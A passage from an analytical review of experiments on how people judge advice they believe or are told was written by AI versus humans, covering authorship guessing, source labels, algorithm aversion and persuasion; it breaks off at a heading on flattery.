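The preference for the machine in personal dilemmas appeared to vanish in the rewritten set, where the researchers found no reliable lead for either source (d = 0.10). They take this as a sign that the wording of a moral judgement influences how acceptable people find it. This fits poorly with their other finding that length, typing errors and first-person words mostly did not predict agreement. If such features don't affect agreement, changing them should not remove a preference.

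The disappearance is the weaker of the two findings. The researchers rewrote davinci-002's answers, which readers had not reliably preferred in the first place. The test behind the claim compares all three sets of answers at once, so it could be significant merely because davinci-003, the only model with a clear lead, differs from the other two sets. The paper reports no direct test of whether the AI's lead in personal dilemmas changed between the original davinci-002 answers and the rewritten ones. In the 2024 version, which pooled all the scenario types, the difference between the three sets fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), and Garcia and colleagues described agreement as unchanged.

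The rewriting probably removed reasons as well as polish. The answer about the injured man gives three reasons after its verdict: a life matters more than possessions, the driver has a responsibility to help, and cleaning the car is a small inconvenience. An invented version within the 120-character limit might read "No, his life matters more than your seats. Just help teh man." This keeps the verdict but only the first reason. If readers like the shorter answer less, it may be because it has fewer arguments.

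### Did the guess come before the disagreement?

Readers were not randomly assigned their beliefs about the source, but formed them while reading the text they were judging. They may have attributed text to a machine because they already disliked it, so the believed-source results don't prove that thinking a machine wrote something makes people disagree with it.

Readers who tend to attribute the answers they agree with to humans can seem strongly biased against AI, even if their guesses about the source have no influence on their agreement. Suppose a reader doesn't care who wrote an answer and agrees with 60 answers out of 100. The reader guesses that a human wrote 60% of the answers they agree with and 40% of those they disagree with. They then agree with 36 of the 52 answers they attribute to humans (69%) and 24 of the 48 they attribute to AI (50%).

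Garcia and colleagues suggested in 2024 that people might agree with a judgement first, then unconsciously credit it to a human because they would be uncomfortable preferring a machine's view. A third explanation is that something in the answer, plausibly cost-benefit language, affects both readers' agreement and their guess about the source. Readers expect such language from machines and also reject many of the verdicts it supports.

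Studies of other kinds of text suggest that people use their opinion of a text when guessing its source. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), an experiment on disinformation, readers correctly attributed AI text to a machine 58.6% of the time when it was fake news and 44.6% when it was legitimate. False stories may differ in style as well as content, and either difference could explain the gap. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026), 63 participants mentioned the quality of the advice when explaining their guesses about AI-written text.

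Researchers at Villanova University gave more than 1,600 people one short story each, and the ChatGPT stories got better ratings than the human ones, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. In two follow-up experiments, other readers saw a human story and an AI story and had to say which was which. TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania* reports that only 39.93% of the 424 readers in the first follow-up got it right. Guessing would very rarely produce so low a figure in a group that size. Perhaps these readers preferred the AI story and assumed the better one was human. If so, the pattern did not hold in the second follow-up, where 51.97% of the 481 readers were right.

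People who like a text don't always credit it to a human. Aharoni and colleagues suspected that readers in their study took the more intelligent passage to be the computer's. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacies in online comments, some participants took illogical reasoning as a sign of a human author, and others took very structured or overconfident writing as a sign of AI. Readers with these habits would tend to credit good arguments to AI. The link between readers' guesses about authorship and their agreement could therefore be positive, negative or near zero, depending on what they think machines are good at.

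Length and typing errors offer a rough test of whether readers' guesses about authorship affected their agreement or their disagreement affected their guesses. Both cues changed the guesses, so if the guesses changed agreement, the cues should also have changed agreement a little. They had no detectable effect on it, as one would expect if the disagreement came first. But the test is weak because the expected effect is tiny. Suppose readers attribute 65% of short answers and 45% of long ones to a human, and believing in a human author raises agreement by 10 percentage points. Length would then change agreement by only 0.2 × 10, or 2 points, which a group of 77 readers could easily miss. Assigning labels at random to the same text is a much better way to test how beliefs about authorship affect agreement.

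### Why a blind rating is not fully blind

If belief does change ratings, then readers' private guesses affect a study that shows no labels. Let *p* be the chance that a reader guesses the source correctly, and assume it is the same for human and AI texts. Let *d* be the number of points that a reader takes off any text they believe a machine wrote. (This *d* is a number of points on the rating scale, not the standardised effect size quoted above.) Readers recognise the AI text with probability *p* and mistake the human text for AI with probability 1 − *p*, so:

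> average loss for the AI text = p × d
>
> average loss for the human text = (1 − p) × d
>
> extra loss for the AI text = pd − (1 − p)d = (2p − 1)d

At *p* = 0.7, close to the rate for davinci-003, the AI text loses 0.4*d* relative to the human text. If *d* is half a point on a seven-point scale, the loss is 0.2 points, so a blind study that found the AI ahead by 0.8 points would have found it ahead by 1.0 if readers had held no view about the source. At *p* = 0.5 there is no loss, because readers mark down both texts equally often. Below 0.5 the AI text gains, and at the 40% accuracy of the first short-story follow-up it would gain 0.2*d*.

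The calculation assumes that readers have the source in mind while they rate. Readers who could identify AI text if asked may not otherwise think about who wrote it. In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, readers usually recognised the machine's text once asked, but hardly any had suspected a machine while rating, so the loss there was close to zero. A warning can make people much better at recognising AI. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI content. In one of them, people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, against 52% for people without the warning. That study had only 21 participants, all women, so the exact figures are unreliable.

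The calculation also assumes that readers are equally accurate on both kinds of text. This is always true when readers know that they have one of each and must say which is which, but it can be false when they judge texts one at a time. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, 56.8% of judgements of text by Claude 3.5 correctly placed it on the AI side of a seven-point scale, but only 31.5% of judgements of human text placed it on the human side. When accuracy differs in this way, 2*p* − 1 is replaced by the share of AI texts that readers attribute to AI minus the share of human texts that they attribute to AI.

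Finally, the correction works only if the mark-down is the same for every reader and text, and if the belief that AI wrote the text causes it. If a reader guesses "AI" because the answer was bad, they would have rated it low anyway, and adding 0.4*d* back to the machine's score would wrongly remove a penalty for the answer's quality.

### How recognisable newer models are

The value of *p* depends on the model and on the reader. Garcia and colleagues collected their data in early 2024 with models that were already old, and they warn that detection rates may differ for later ones. Recent evidence comes mostly from other kinds of writing, where *p* at first sight appears close to 0.5. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text that Ramos collected from studies published in 2025 and 2026, only two are clearly above chance. In one of these studies, which used material similar to the advice columns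 discussed earlier, 45 licensed mental health clinicians could not tell AI answers to newspaper readers' questions from experts' answers. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), which covers 2,318 judgements of news text, people failed to identify machine writing regardless of the model's size or family.

Ramos's count understates how well people recognise AI text, however, because he based the margins of error on the number of raters and ignored how many texts each one judged. Several of the studies had fewer than ten raters. With two raters, even a perfect score gives an interval that starts at about 34%, so such a study could never count as clearly above chance. One of the studies he includes had two raters, who identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

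Averages also hide large differences in how well readers recognise AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half written by a language model from the same headlines. Four people who never used language models for writing labelled 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles as AI-written, but they also labelled about half the human articles that way, and their confidence was still 4.03 on a five-point scale. Five frequent users correctly identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled only about 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles, which included some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Paraphrasing the text or instructing the model to sound human did not fool them as a group, although one of the five missed every o1-pro article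 written under such instructions.

The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words the models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". With these figures, the AI text would lose about 0.05*d* among the inexperienced readers and 0.89*d* among the frequent users. The same blind study could therefore give different results as more people learn to recognise AI prose.

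Averaging over both kinds of reader could also mislead if the readers who recognise AI text most often mind it least. Suppose half the readers are frequent users who take off 0.1 points when they recognise AI text, and the other half are inexperienced readers who take off 0.9. Weighting each mark-down by that group's recognition rate gives a true average loss of (0.89 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ÷ 2, or about 0.07 points. Multiplying the average recognition rate by the average mark-down gives 0.47 × 0.5, or about 0.24 points, which is more than three times the true loss.

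Recognition also depends on what researchers ask the model to do. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) had people chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, and GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, 21% of the time. Some of that difference may come from the models, but people still chose Llama 3.1 56% of the time when it had the same persona. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) selected the most human-sounding pieces of relationship advice from people and from a model, all written under instructions to sound human. On a scale where 5 means definitely human, the model's pieces averaged 4.40 and the human ones 4.87. A blind study that uses a chatbot's default style will probably have a higher *p*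 than one that asks for imitation, as Meincke and colleagues did with the ethicist's column.

Language models' default style seems to come largely from the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to be helpful and to write what raters prefer. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after this training. Both versions continued the same human-written openings at about the same length. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 9.2% of the texts written by the models before the training and 98.5% of those written after it. These results come from a program, not from human readers, but they suggest that the training that makes answers more agreeable also makes them easier to recognise. In a blind rating, the first effect would raise scores and the second would lower them,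 at least among readers who mark AI text down.

Software is getting better at recognising AI text. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), language models read 860 documents and judged separately whether a human or an AI had supplied the ideas and the prose. GPT-4o got both right 27% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the best current models got both right 91% of the time. All the models read the same documents, so GPT-4o missed signs that were there. It is unclear whether ordinary readers will learn to see them too. In *Confidence without consensus?*, reviewers of urology abstracts judged Claude's to be nearly as human as the real ones.

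Garcia and colleagues attribute the belief gap to people favouring their own group, not to anything about a particular model, so they expect it to outlast the GPT-3.5 models. Their data give some reason to doubt this. In the personal dilemmas, the gap was large with davinci-002 but close to zero with the newer davinci-003, even though davinci-003 was easier for readers to recognise.

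## Ratings when the source is disclosed

Garcia and colleagues had to rely on readers' own guesses about the source, but other researchers have randomly assigned labels to the same text. Meincke and colleagues did this with moral advice in the main experiment after their pilot, and other teams have done it with health messages, relationship advice, advertisements and financial advice. Labels usually improve the human text's ratings relative to the AI text's, but results differ on whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them.

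### The experiment with the ethicist's column

The main experiment is a registered report, which means the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected data. They recruited people through Prolific, randomly assigned 658 of them to three groups, and kept 642 after exclusions. Each person saw five of the pilot's 20 dilemmas.

| Group | What people saw | What they had to say | Share of choices for the AI |
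|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice (219 people) | The dilemma only | Whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Sources shown (211 people) | The dilemma and both answers, truthfully labelled | Which answer was more useful to the letter writer | 46.8% |
| Sources hidden (212 people) | The dilemma and both answers, without labels | Which answer was more useful to the letter writer | 53.7% |

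The paper's abstract describes these results as a fall in algorithm aversion from 72.6% to 53.2% and then to 46.3%, which are the shares of choices that went to the human. But the last figure can't measure algorithm aversion, because people in the third group did not know which answer came from an algorithm. Most of those who chose the columnist Appiah's answer presumably thought it was better.

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is also hard to interpret because the question changed between the first group and the second. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the second compared two finished answers. Someone could prefer to ask a human expert and still find GPT-4's answer more useful after reading both. The new wording departed from the registered plan, and Meincke and colleagues accept that it may explain some of the rise. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers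 Prefer Human Advice over AI*, which summarises a meta-analysis, similarly distinguishes judging advice as a bystander from deciding whether to follow it. It reports a strong preference for humans when people have to decide.

Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023), in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, tested the effect of experience while keeping the question the same. About 1,000 Americans read two pieces of advice on tackling fake news, one by ChatGPT and one by a human expert, and rated both without knowing who had written them. The researchers then told half of the participants which was which. Everyone next chose whether a human expert or an AI should advise them on a different problem, such as global warming. Participants who had been told chose the AI 32% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. Among those who had been told, the more a person had preferred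 ChatGPT's advice, the more likely they were to choose the AI. Good experience with AI advice therefore seems to make people more willing to ask for it, although the 9-point gain is about half the 19-point rise in the ethics experiment.

In four of the 20 ethics dilemmas, people who had read the labelled answers chose the AI less often than people who had read none. These dilemmas were less emotional than the rest. One was about moving unattended beach gear, and another was about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. Meincke and colleagues noticed that Appiah told these letter writers clearly what to do, whereas GPT-4's advice was more abstract. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, but it suggests that readers responded to the content of the answers even when they could see the labels.

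Only a comparison of the second and third groups isolates the effect of disclosure, because both groups read the same answers and were asked the same question. Showing the sources cut the AI's share of choices by 6.9 percentage points, or about one choice in 14. Hiding them multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by 1.38, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 1.73. No single dilemma clearly accounted for the difference.

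A programming error removed the attention checks that should have followed each dilemma. In the only remaining check, at the start of the survey, people had to write the sum of 3 and 2 as a word. Careless people choose more or less at random, which pulls both groups towards 50%. If one choice in ten was random, the gap among the careful choices would have been 6.9 ÷ 0.9, or about 7.7 points. So the missing checks probably made the label effect look slightly smaller than it was.

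### Whether the AI lost or the expert gained

The choices alone cannot show whether the label effect came from algorithm aversion or human favouritism, but ratings of each answer can help. People in the second and third groups also rated the usefulness of each answer from 1 to 7. Meincke and colleagues fitted this equation to the 4,230 ratings, in an analysis that was not part of the registered plan:

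> rating = 4.895 + 0.284 × expert + 0.152 × hidden − 0.395 × expert × hidden

"Hidden" is 1 when readers saw no labels and 0 when they did. "Expert" is 1 for the expert, although the notes to the paper's table contradict each other. In the row label, 1 stands for the expert, but in the caption it stands for the AI, and according to a note, positive numbers favour the AI. In the paper's text, the expert was ahead by 0.28 points when readers saw the sources, and the AI was ahead by 0.11, which was not a reliable lead, when they did not. The equation gives these results only if 1 stands for the expert.

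| | Sources hidden | Sources shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 5.05 | 4.90 | −0.15 |
| Appiah's answers | 4.94 | 5.18 | +0.24 |
| Appiah's lead | −0.11 | 0.28 | +0.39 |

About three-fifths of the shift came from higher ratings for Appiah and two-fifths from lower ratings for GPT-4, so on these figures human favouritism was the larger effect. The drop in GPT-4's ratings was not statistically significant, and the article includes no separate test of the rise in Appiah's.

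The total shift of 0.39 points in the lead is much better established than how much of it came from each answer's rating. Each reader rated both answers, so a generous reader raises both ratings and leaves the lead unchanged. But measuring the change in each answer's rating requires comparing two different groups of readers. If the readers who saw labels happened to be more generous by just 0.05 points, the true changes would be about −0.20 and +0.19, a nearly even split.

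Appiah's ratings may also have risen more because people respect experts than because they prefer humans, and labeling his advice as an ordinary person's might have raised the ratings less.

### Labels on other kinds of text

A 2023 advertising study found that people favoured texts they knew were written by humans, but showed no algorithm aversion. About 1,200 people rated advertisements and campaign messages written by GPT-4 and by professional copywriters from a large consulting firm. People who knew that a professional had written a text would pay about 20% more for it than people who knew nothing about its author. Knowing that GPT-4 had written a text made no reliable difference. The researchers argued that this was not simply respect for professionals, because a third group gave no higher ratings after learning that some of the texts might come from top professionals. But that group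 did not know which texts these were, so they had little reason to rate any particular one higher.

Böhm and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that people are averse to the AI adviser but not to its advice. They asked 1,003 people to judge answers about social problems such as migration and pandemic preparedness, written by ChatGPT or taken from interviews with experts. The AI label lowered the rating of the author's competence from 5.35 to 4.95 on a seven-point scale. The human label raised it from 5.32 to 5.47, but this change was not reliable. Labels made no meaningful difference to ratings of the text itself. In two further experiments with advice on personal problems, such as saving money or quitting smoking, an AI label again lowered the author's rating but not the text's.

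One sentence in the paper's methods section casts doubt on that conclusion because it describes people in the labelled groups as rating the content without knowing who the author was. If that were true, the label could not have affected those ratings. But the sentence was probably meant to describe the unlabelled groups, since the rest of the paper describes the labelled groups as knowing who the author was.

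Messages by anonymous human authors seem to gain little in ratings when their source is labeled. Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, asked 142 young adults to rate warnings about vaping on a five-point scale. Half the warnings were written by Bloom, an early open model, and half were taken from Twitter. The average rating of the AI messages fell from 4.31 without labels to 4.23 with them, while the average for the tweets rose from 4.18 to 4.21. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but together they narrowed the AI's lead from 0.13 to 0.02 (p = 0.031). When the same people ranked the messages from best to worst, labels made no significant difference. In a second experiment, the effect of labels on ratings depended on how negatively people viewed AI.

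In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) showed people dating advice written by ChatGPT, telling some that ChatGPT had written it and others that another online worker had. Quality ratings were 5.41 under the ChatGPT label and 5.74 under the human one. This experiment had no unlabelled group, but different people in an earlier experiment rated the same advice 6.02 without a label, so there is no sign that the human label raised ratings. The comparison is rough because the earlier group read ChatGPT's advice beside a weaker human answer, which may have raised its rating.

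These results would make sense if readers favour experts more than humans in general, but they don't prove it, because the experiments also differed in topic, scale and model. *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, by Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, reports a much larger preference for a plain human label. Raters could not tell human and AI texts apart without labels, but they favoured texts labelled "Human Generated" by a preference score of over 30%.

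### What readers assume when there is no label

Algorithm aversion and human favouritism are also harder to separate than these comparisons suggest, because readers without a label make their own guesses about the author. Let *d* again be the number of points that readers take off a text they believe a machine wrote, and let *u* be the share of them who believe this when they see no label. The average unlabelled rating is then already down by *u* × *d*. If everyone believes the labels:

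> loss from the AI label = (1 − u) × d
>
> gain from the human label = u × d

The loss and the gain add up to *d*, and *u* is the gain's share of it. In the ethics experiment, a *d* of 0.39 and a *u* of 0.62 would give a loss of 0.15 and a gain of 0.24, which are the changes in the table above. For the competence ratings of Böhm and colleagues, a *d* of 0.55 and a *u* of 0.27 would give their loss of 0.40 and gain of 0.15. The first team would report human favouritism and the second algorithm aversion, although readers in both studies simply preferred a human author.

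The values of *u* are at least plausible. In the study by Böhm and colleagues, readers who saw no label leaned towards a human author, with an average guess of about 3.3 on a scale from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely an AI). That was in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release. Readers may have become more suspicious by the time of the ethics experiment, but the article does not report what those who saw no label believed. The explanation does not fit the advertising experiment, where the AI label did not lower ratings. To fit, it would need every reader who saw no label to have assumed that a machine wrote the text, though the researchers had not mentioned AI to them.

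To separate aversion from favouritism, researchers would have to ask the readers shown no labels who they thought had written each text, preferably after collecting the ratings.

### Varying the label and the style together

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, varied both the source label and the writing style. For each of eight money problems, they wrote one version of the advice in the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, one in the structured style of a financial planner, and one in the chatty style of an online forum. The facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning stayed the same across the three versions. The 285 participants saw the advice with a label that matched its style, a label that did not match, or no label. Because the researchers produced every version, a "correct" label means only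 one that fits the style.

Without labels, readers rated the planner's style above the AI style on eight of ten questions, including overall quality (by 0.34 points out of seven). The content was the same, so this lead came from the style. Correct labels hardly changed it, widening the planner's lead in quality by 0.06 points, which was not a reliable difference.

AI-style advice was rated higher with a source label than without one, whether the label was true or false. Its rating for how well it fitted the person's situation rose by 0.35 points under a false planner or forum label and by 0.33 under the true AI label. Its rating for overall quality rose by 0.40 under the false labels and by 0.30 under the true one. Only the first of these two quality gains was statistically significant, but that does not show that they differ from each other. The researchers emphasise the gains from false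 labels, but readers may simply have liked seeing a source.

This table compares how labels changed the ratings of AI and human texts. For the financial advice, "human" means the planner's style.

| Study | What readers rated | AI text | Human text | Shift in the human's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues | Usefulness (1 to 7) | −0.15 | +0.24 | 0.39 |
| Böhm and colleagues | Author's competence (1 to 7) | −0.40 | +0.15 | 0.55 |
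| Lim and Schmälzle | Effect of the message (1 to 5) | −0.08 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Overall quality (1 to 7) | +0.30 | +0.36 | 0.06 (not reliable) |

The finance study was too small to show whether label effects had faded by 2026. Another shift in its quality ratings, of 0.35 points, was not statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed an effect nearly as large as the one in the ethics experiment. Label effects may have faded, since two-thirds of the people in the finance study had already used AI for their own finances, and the two studies from 2023 used text from much weaker models. An even older experiment with GPT-3, which Lim and Schmälzle describe, found that readers preferred GPT-3's vaccination messages to those of the US Centers for Disease Control when neither had a label, but rated messages lower when they were labelled as AI-written.

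Kapadia and colleagues also found that differences between the writing styles were most visible when the advice had an AI label. They suggest that people read more critically when they think a machine wrote the advice and defer more when they think an expert did. The result was exploratory, but if it is right, an AI label could make ratings depend more on the text while also lowering them.

### When a markdown is reasonable

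Calling a label effect a bias assumes that readers can judge the advice from the text alone. This is nearly true of short answers such as the ones about the cat, which give all their reasons and rely on facts that the reader can check. But most advice contains claims that the reader has to take on trust.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes deferring to an adviser from weighing the adviser's reasons. A person who defers believes something because a credible source said it, so the source is most of the evidence. A person who weighs the reasons can learn even from someone they don't trust at all, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it. People often do both at once. Rating advice lower because of its source makes sense to the extent that the reader is deferring.

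Knowing the source of a text can help readers judge how likely it is to contain mistakes they would miss. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated doctors' and a language model's answers to medical questions and could not reliably tell them apart. They rated even the model answers that physicians had judged low in accuracy about as highly as the doctors' answers, so they evidently missed many of the errors.

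The size of a fair markdown can be worked out roughly:

> fair markdown = difference in the rate of hidden errors × points lost to an error

Suppose a sound answer deserves 5.5 out of 7 and one with a serious hidden error deserves 2, a loss of 3.5 points. If GPT-4 makes such errors 11 percentage points more often than Appiah, a reader should rate its answers about 0.39 points (0.11 × 3.5) lower than answers by Appiah that look equally good, which equals the whole shift in the ethics experiment. The pilot contained at least one possible error of this kind, in the answer to the letter about the trust fund, where GPT-4's argument did not account for what the man had already told his spouse. Nobody has counted how often each adviser made such errors in the 20 dilemmas, so readers may have lowered their ratings too much, too little or by about the right amount.

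Accountability is another reason to care about the source. Appiah publishes under his own name, so bad advice can damage his reputation, whereas GPT-4 has no comparable reputation to damage. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) raises the related worry that an AI system which endorses harming someone may let the people behind the decision avoid responsibility. Accountability affects whether it is wise to rely on an adviser, but a lack of it does not make the adviser's argument any worse.

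Experience matters more for some ratings than for others. Osborne and Bailey found that the ChatGPT label lowered ratings of the dating advice's authenticity by 0.76 points and of its quality by only 0.34. "Authentic" partly describes the author, so a reader who learns that the author has never been on a date has a good reason to lower that rating. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because the dating question included the word "authentic". In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, one participant objected to a robot adviser, saying that a computer program "does not know moral correctness". Others accepted that the system might be well informed but did not trust its moral reasoning, even when its advice matched their own view.

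Learning that an AI wrote a text can also give readers a reason to rate it higher, if they are convinced by the usual argument for AI advisers. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* summarises that argument as the claim that AI advisers may be more consistent and impartial than people because they lack personal prejudices and emotional involvement. It also reports the criticism that this assumes fixed moral principles, when moral values change with culture and circumstances.

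### Expecting a machine to count lives

People also use the label to predict what kind of moral reasoning an adviser will give in future. Myers and Everett ran four experiments with 2,604 people in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read about advisers who faced dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a bridge. Each participant saw only human or only AI advisers, and everyone saw both utilitarian advice, which accepted the harm, and advice against it.

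Across the experiments, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and they distrusted utilitarian advice from either. They also expected AI to be utilitarian. Even people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser in future more often than with a human one.

Earlier research found that people distrust humans who would push the man off the bridge. Myers and Everett explain that such people seem less committed to others, and perhaps less predictable. In one of the earlier studies, the distrust was weaker when the person said the decision had been very hard. Readers may therefore treat a verdict as a clue to the adviser's character, which matters if they might ask for advice again.

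The expectation that AI is utilitarian did not match the verdicts of the GPT-3.5 models that Garcia and colleagues tested. An accurate expectation would justify some caution, but readers who marked down these models' answers because they expected cold calculation would have been relying on a false belief about the source. Models also change quickly, and the label "AI" covers systems that may reason quite differently.

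People do not always think less of a machine that recommends sacrificing one person to save several. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people attributed more moral agency to a competent-sounding chatbot when the stakes were high, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. This does not contradict Myers and Everett, since people can see an adviser as a more capable moral agent and still not trust it.

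## Whether a label changes what people do with the advice

People who trust an adviser less may still do what it recommends. Suppose the man who let his sister's cat out learns that a chatbot wrote the advice to tell her. He might think less of the text, trust the chatbot less, feel less inclined to tell her, or decide not to. A label can change one of these outcomes without changing the others. Meincke and colleagues found that labels shifted choices between two answers by about seven percentage points, but they measured only what readers thought of the text. Other researchers measure whether readers' own opinions move towards the advice. Readers can change an opinion in a survey without consequences, so this measure is closer to intending to follow the advice than to acting on it.

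### Lying about a die roll

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, measured what people did when given a chance to lie for money. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, so nobody could check an individual report. Reports earned from 50p for a one to £3 for a six, in steps of 50p, but only a randomly chosen tenth of participants were paid. Honest reports would average about 3.5, so a clearly higher average means that some people lied.

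Another 367 people had written advice for these participants. Some stood to earn £3 if their reader reported honestly, and others if their reader reported a six. The researchers used this advice to train GPT-J, an early open model, to write both honest and dishonest advice. They screened the human and AI texts in the same way and kept 20 honest and 20 dishonest texts from each source. The 1,817 participants were in nine groups. One group got no advice, and the other eight covered every combination of honest or dishonest advice, human or AI author, and hidden or labelled source.

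| Average report | AI, source hidden | AI, labelled | Human, source hidden | Human, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to be honest | 4.00 | 4.07 | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| Advice to lie | 4.59 | 4.61 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

(The labelled figures other than 4.61 come from adding up the paper's regression coefficients.)

People who got no advice reported 3.98 on average, so they already lied a little. Dishonest AI advice raised the average to 4.59 when the source was hidden and 4.61 when readers knew an AI wrote it. The 95% interval for the label's effect runs from −0.24 to 0.29. The label is unlikely to have removed most of the advice's effect, but it could have removed up to 40% without the experiment detecting it. Honest advice made no reliable difference, whoever wrote it.

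Participants in the hidden-source groups couldn't tell who had written the advice. When offered a chance of a £1 prize for a correct guess, 401 of 803 guessed correctly, or about half. The label therefore gave readers information they couldn't get from the text. But the researchers had told the hidden-source groups that there was a 50% chance the author was an AI, so the label only replaced that 50% chance with certainty. Comparing labelled AI advice with labelled human advice avoids this problem, and those averages are almost identical, although the texts differ. The AI label also explained that the algorithm had learned from advice written by other participants, so some readers may have thought of its advice as indirectly human.

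An earlier version, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), used the even older GPT-2 and had participants play in pairs. Both players earned money only if they reported the same number, and higher matching numbers paid more. Among the players who reported first, AI advice encouraging dishonesty raised the average reported number from 4.22 to 4.99 when its source was hidden, and labels again made no detectable difference. Readers guessed the source correctly 52.95% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance.

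These results are mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 and GPT-J predate ChatGPT and are far weaker than current models. People today also have much more experience with AI advice, which could make them more or less willing to follow it.

### Opinions about dilemmas and policies

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each one of six answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. Each participant then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people requires either diverting a runaway trolley towards one person or pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it.

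A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), reports the percentages for the bridge case. When ChatGPT was named as the adviser, 63% of those advised to push the stranger thought it right to do so, compared with 25% of those advised not to. When the advice to push came from the moral adviser, 72% agreed with it. Naming ChatGPT may have weakened the advice a little in the bridge case, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), and there was no sign of a difference in the other case.

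In Krügel and colleagues' experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice. But the judgements participants thought they would have made still depended on which advice they had read. Since the advice was assigned at random, the two groups' judgements without it should have been about the same. People evidently underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

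The researchers analysed only the 767 people (41%) who could afterwards identify both the adviser and the advice. They had planned this in advance, but people who remember the advice may be the ones it influenced most. Dropping the others can also make the groups no longer comparable, because people who remember that a chatbot advised them may differ from people who remember a moral adviser.

Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 after learning it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some of the 189 participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100), and as more trustworthy when recommending the generous option. They rated the advice itself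 about the same under either label.

On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice, and the label did not significantly change this gap. But the margin of error on the label's effect was about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the gap. Participants trusted the philosopher more, but the experiment was too small to show that the two advisers were equally persuasive.

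A second experiment separated trust from influence more clearly. First, 490 people asked questions of a chatbot that gave one group useful answers and the other useless ones. The useless chatbot suggested that one person with idle teammates hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People rated its advice about 71 points lower than the useful chatbot's on a 100-point scale. Both groups then read the same prepared advice on a dilemma, and Landes and colleagues found no sign that this advice influenced people less when it came from the useless chatbot.

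A larger test of labels used political messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was labelled as coming from an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or had no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose by about one point less under the AI label than under the human one, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Nearly everyone shown the AI label believed it. When the researchers excluded people who doubted their label, the difference grew to 1.8 points and came close to significance (p = 0.063), so a small label effect remains possible.

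Other studies have found larger effects, though often on different outcomes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research published up to October 2025, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments as less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. In another experiment, about legal problems, the label clearly affected what people intended to do. They were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's until they learned the sources. But Böhm and colleagues found that an AI label lowered people's opinion of the author's competence without changing their intention to use or share the advice.

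### Warnings about flattery

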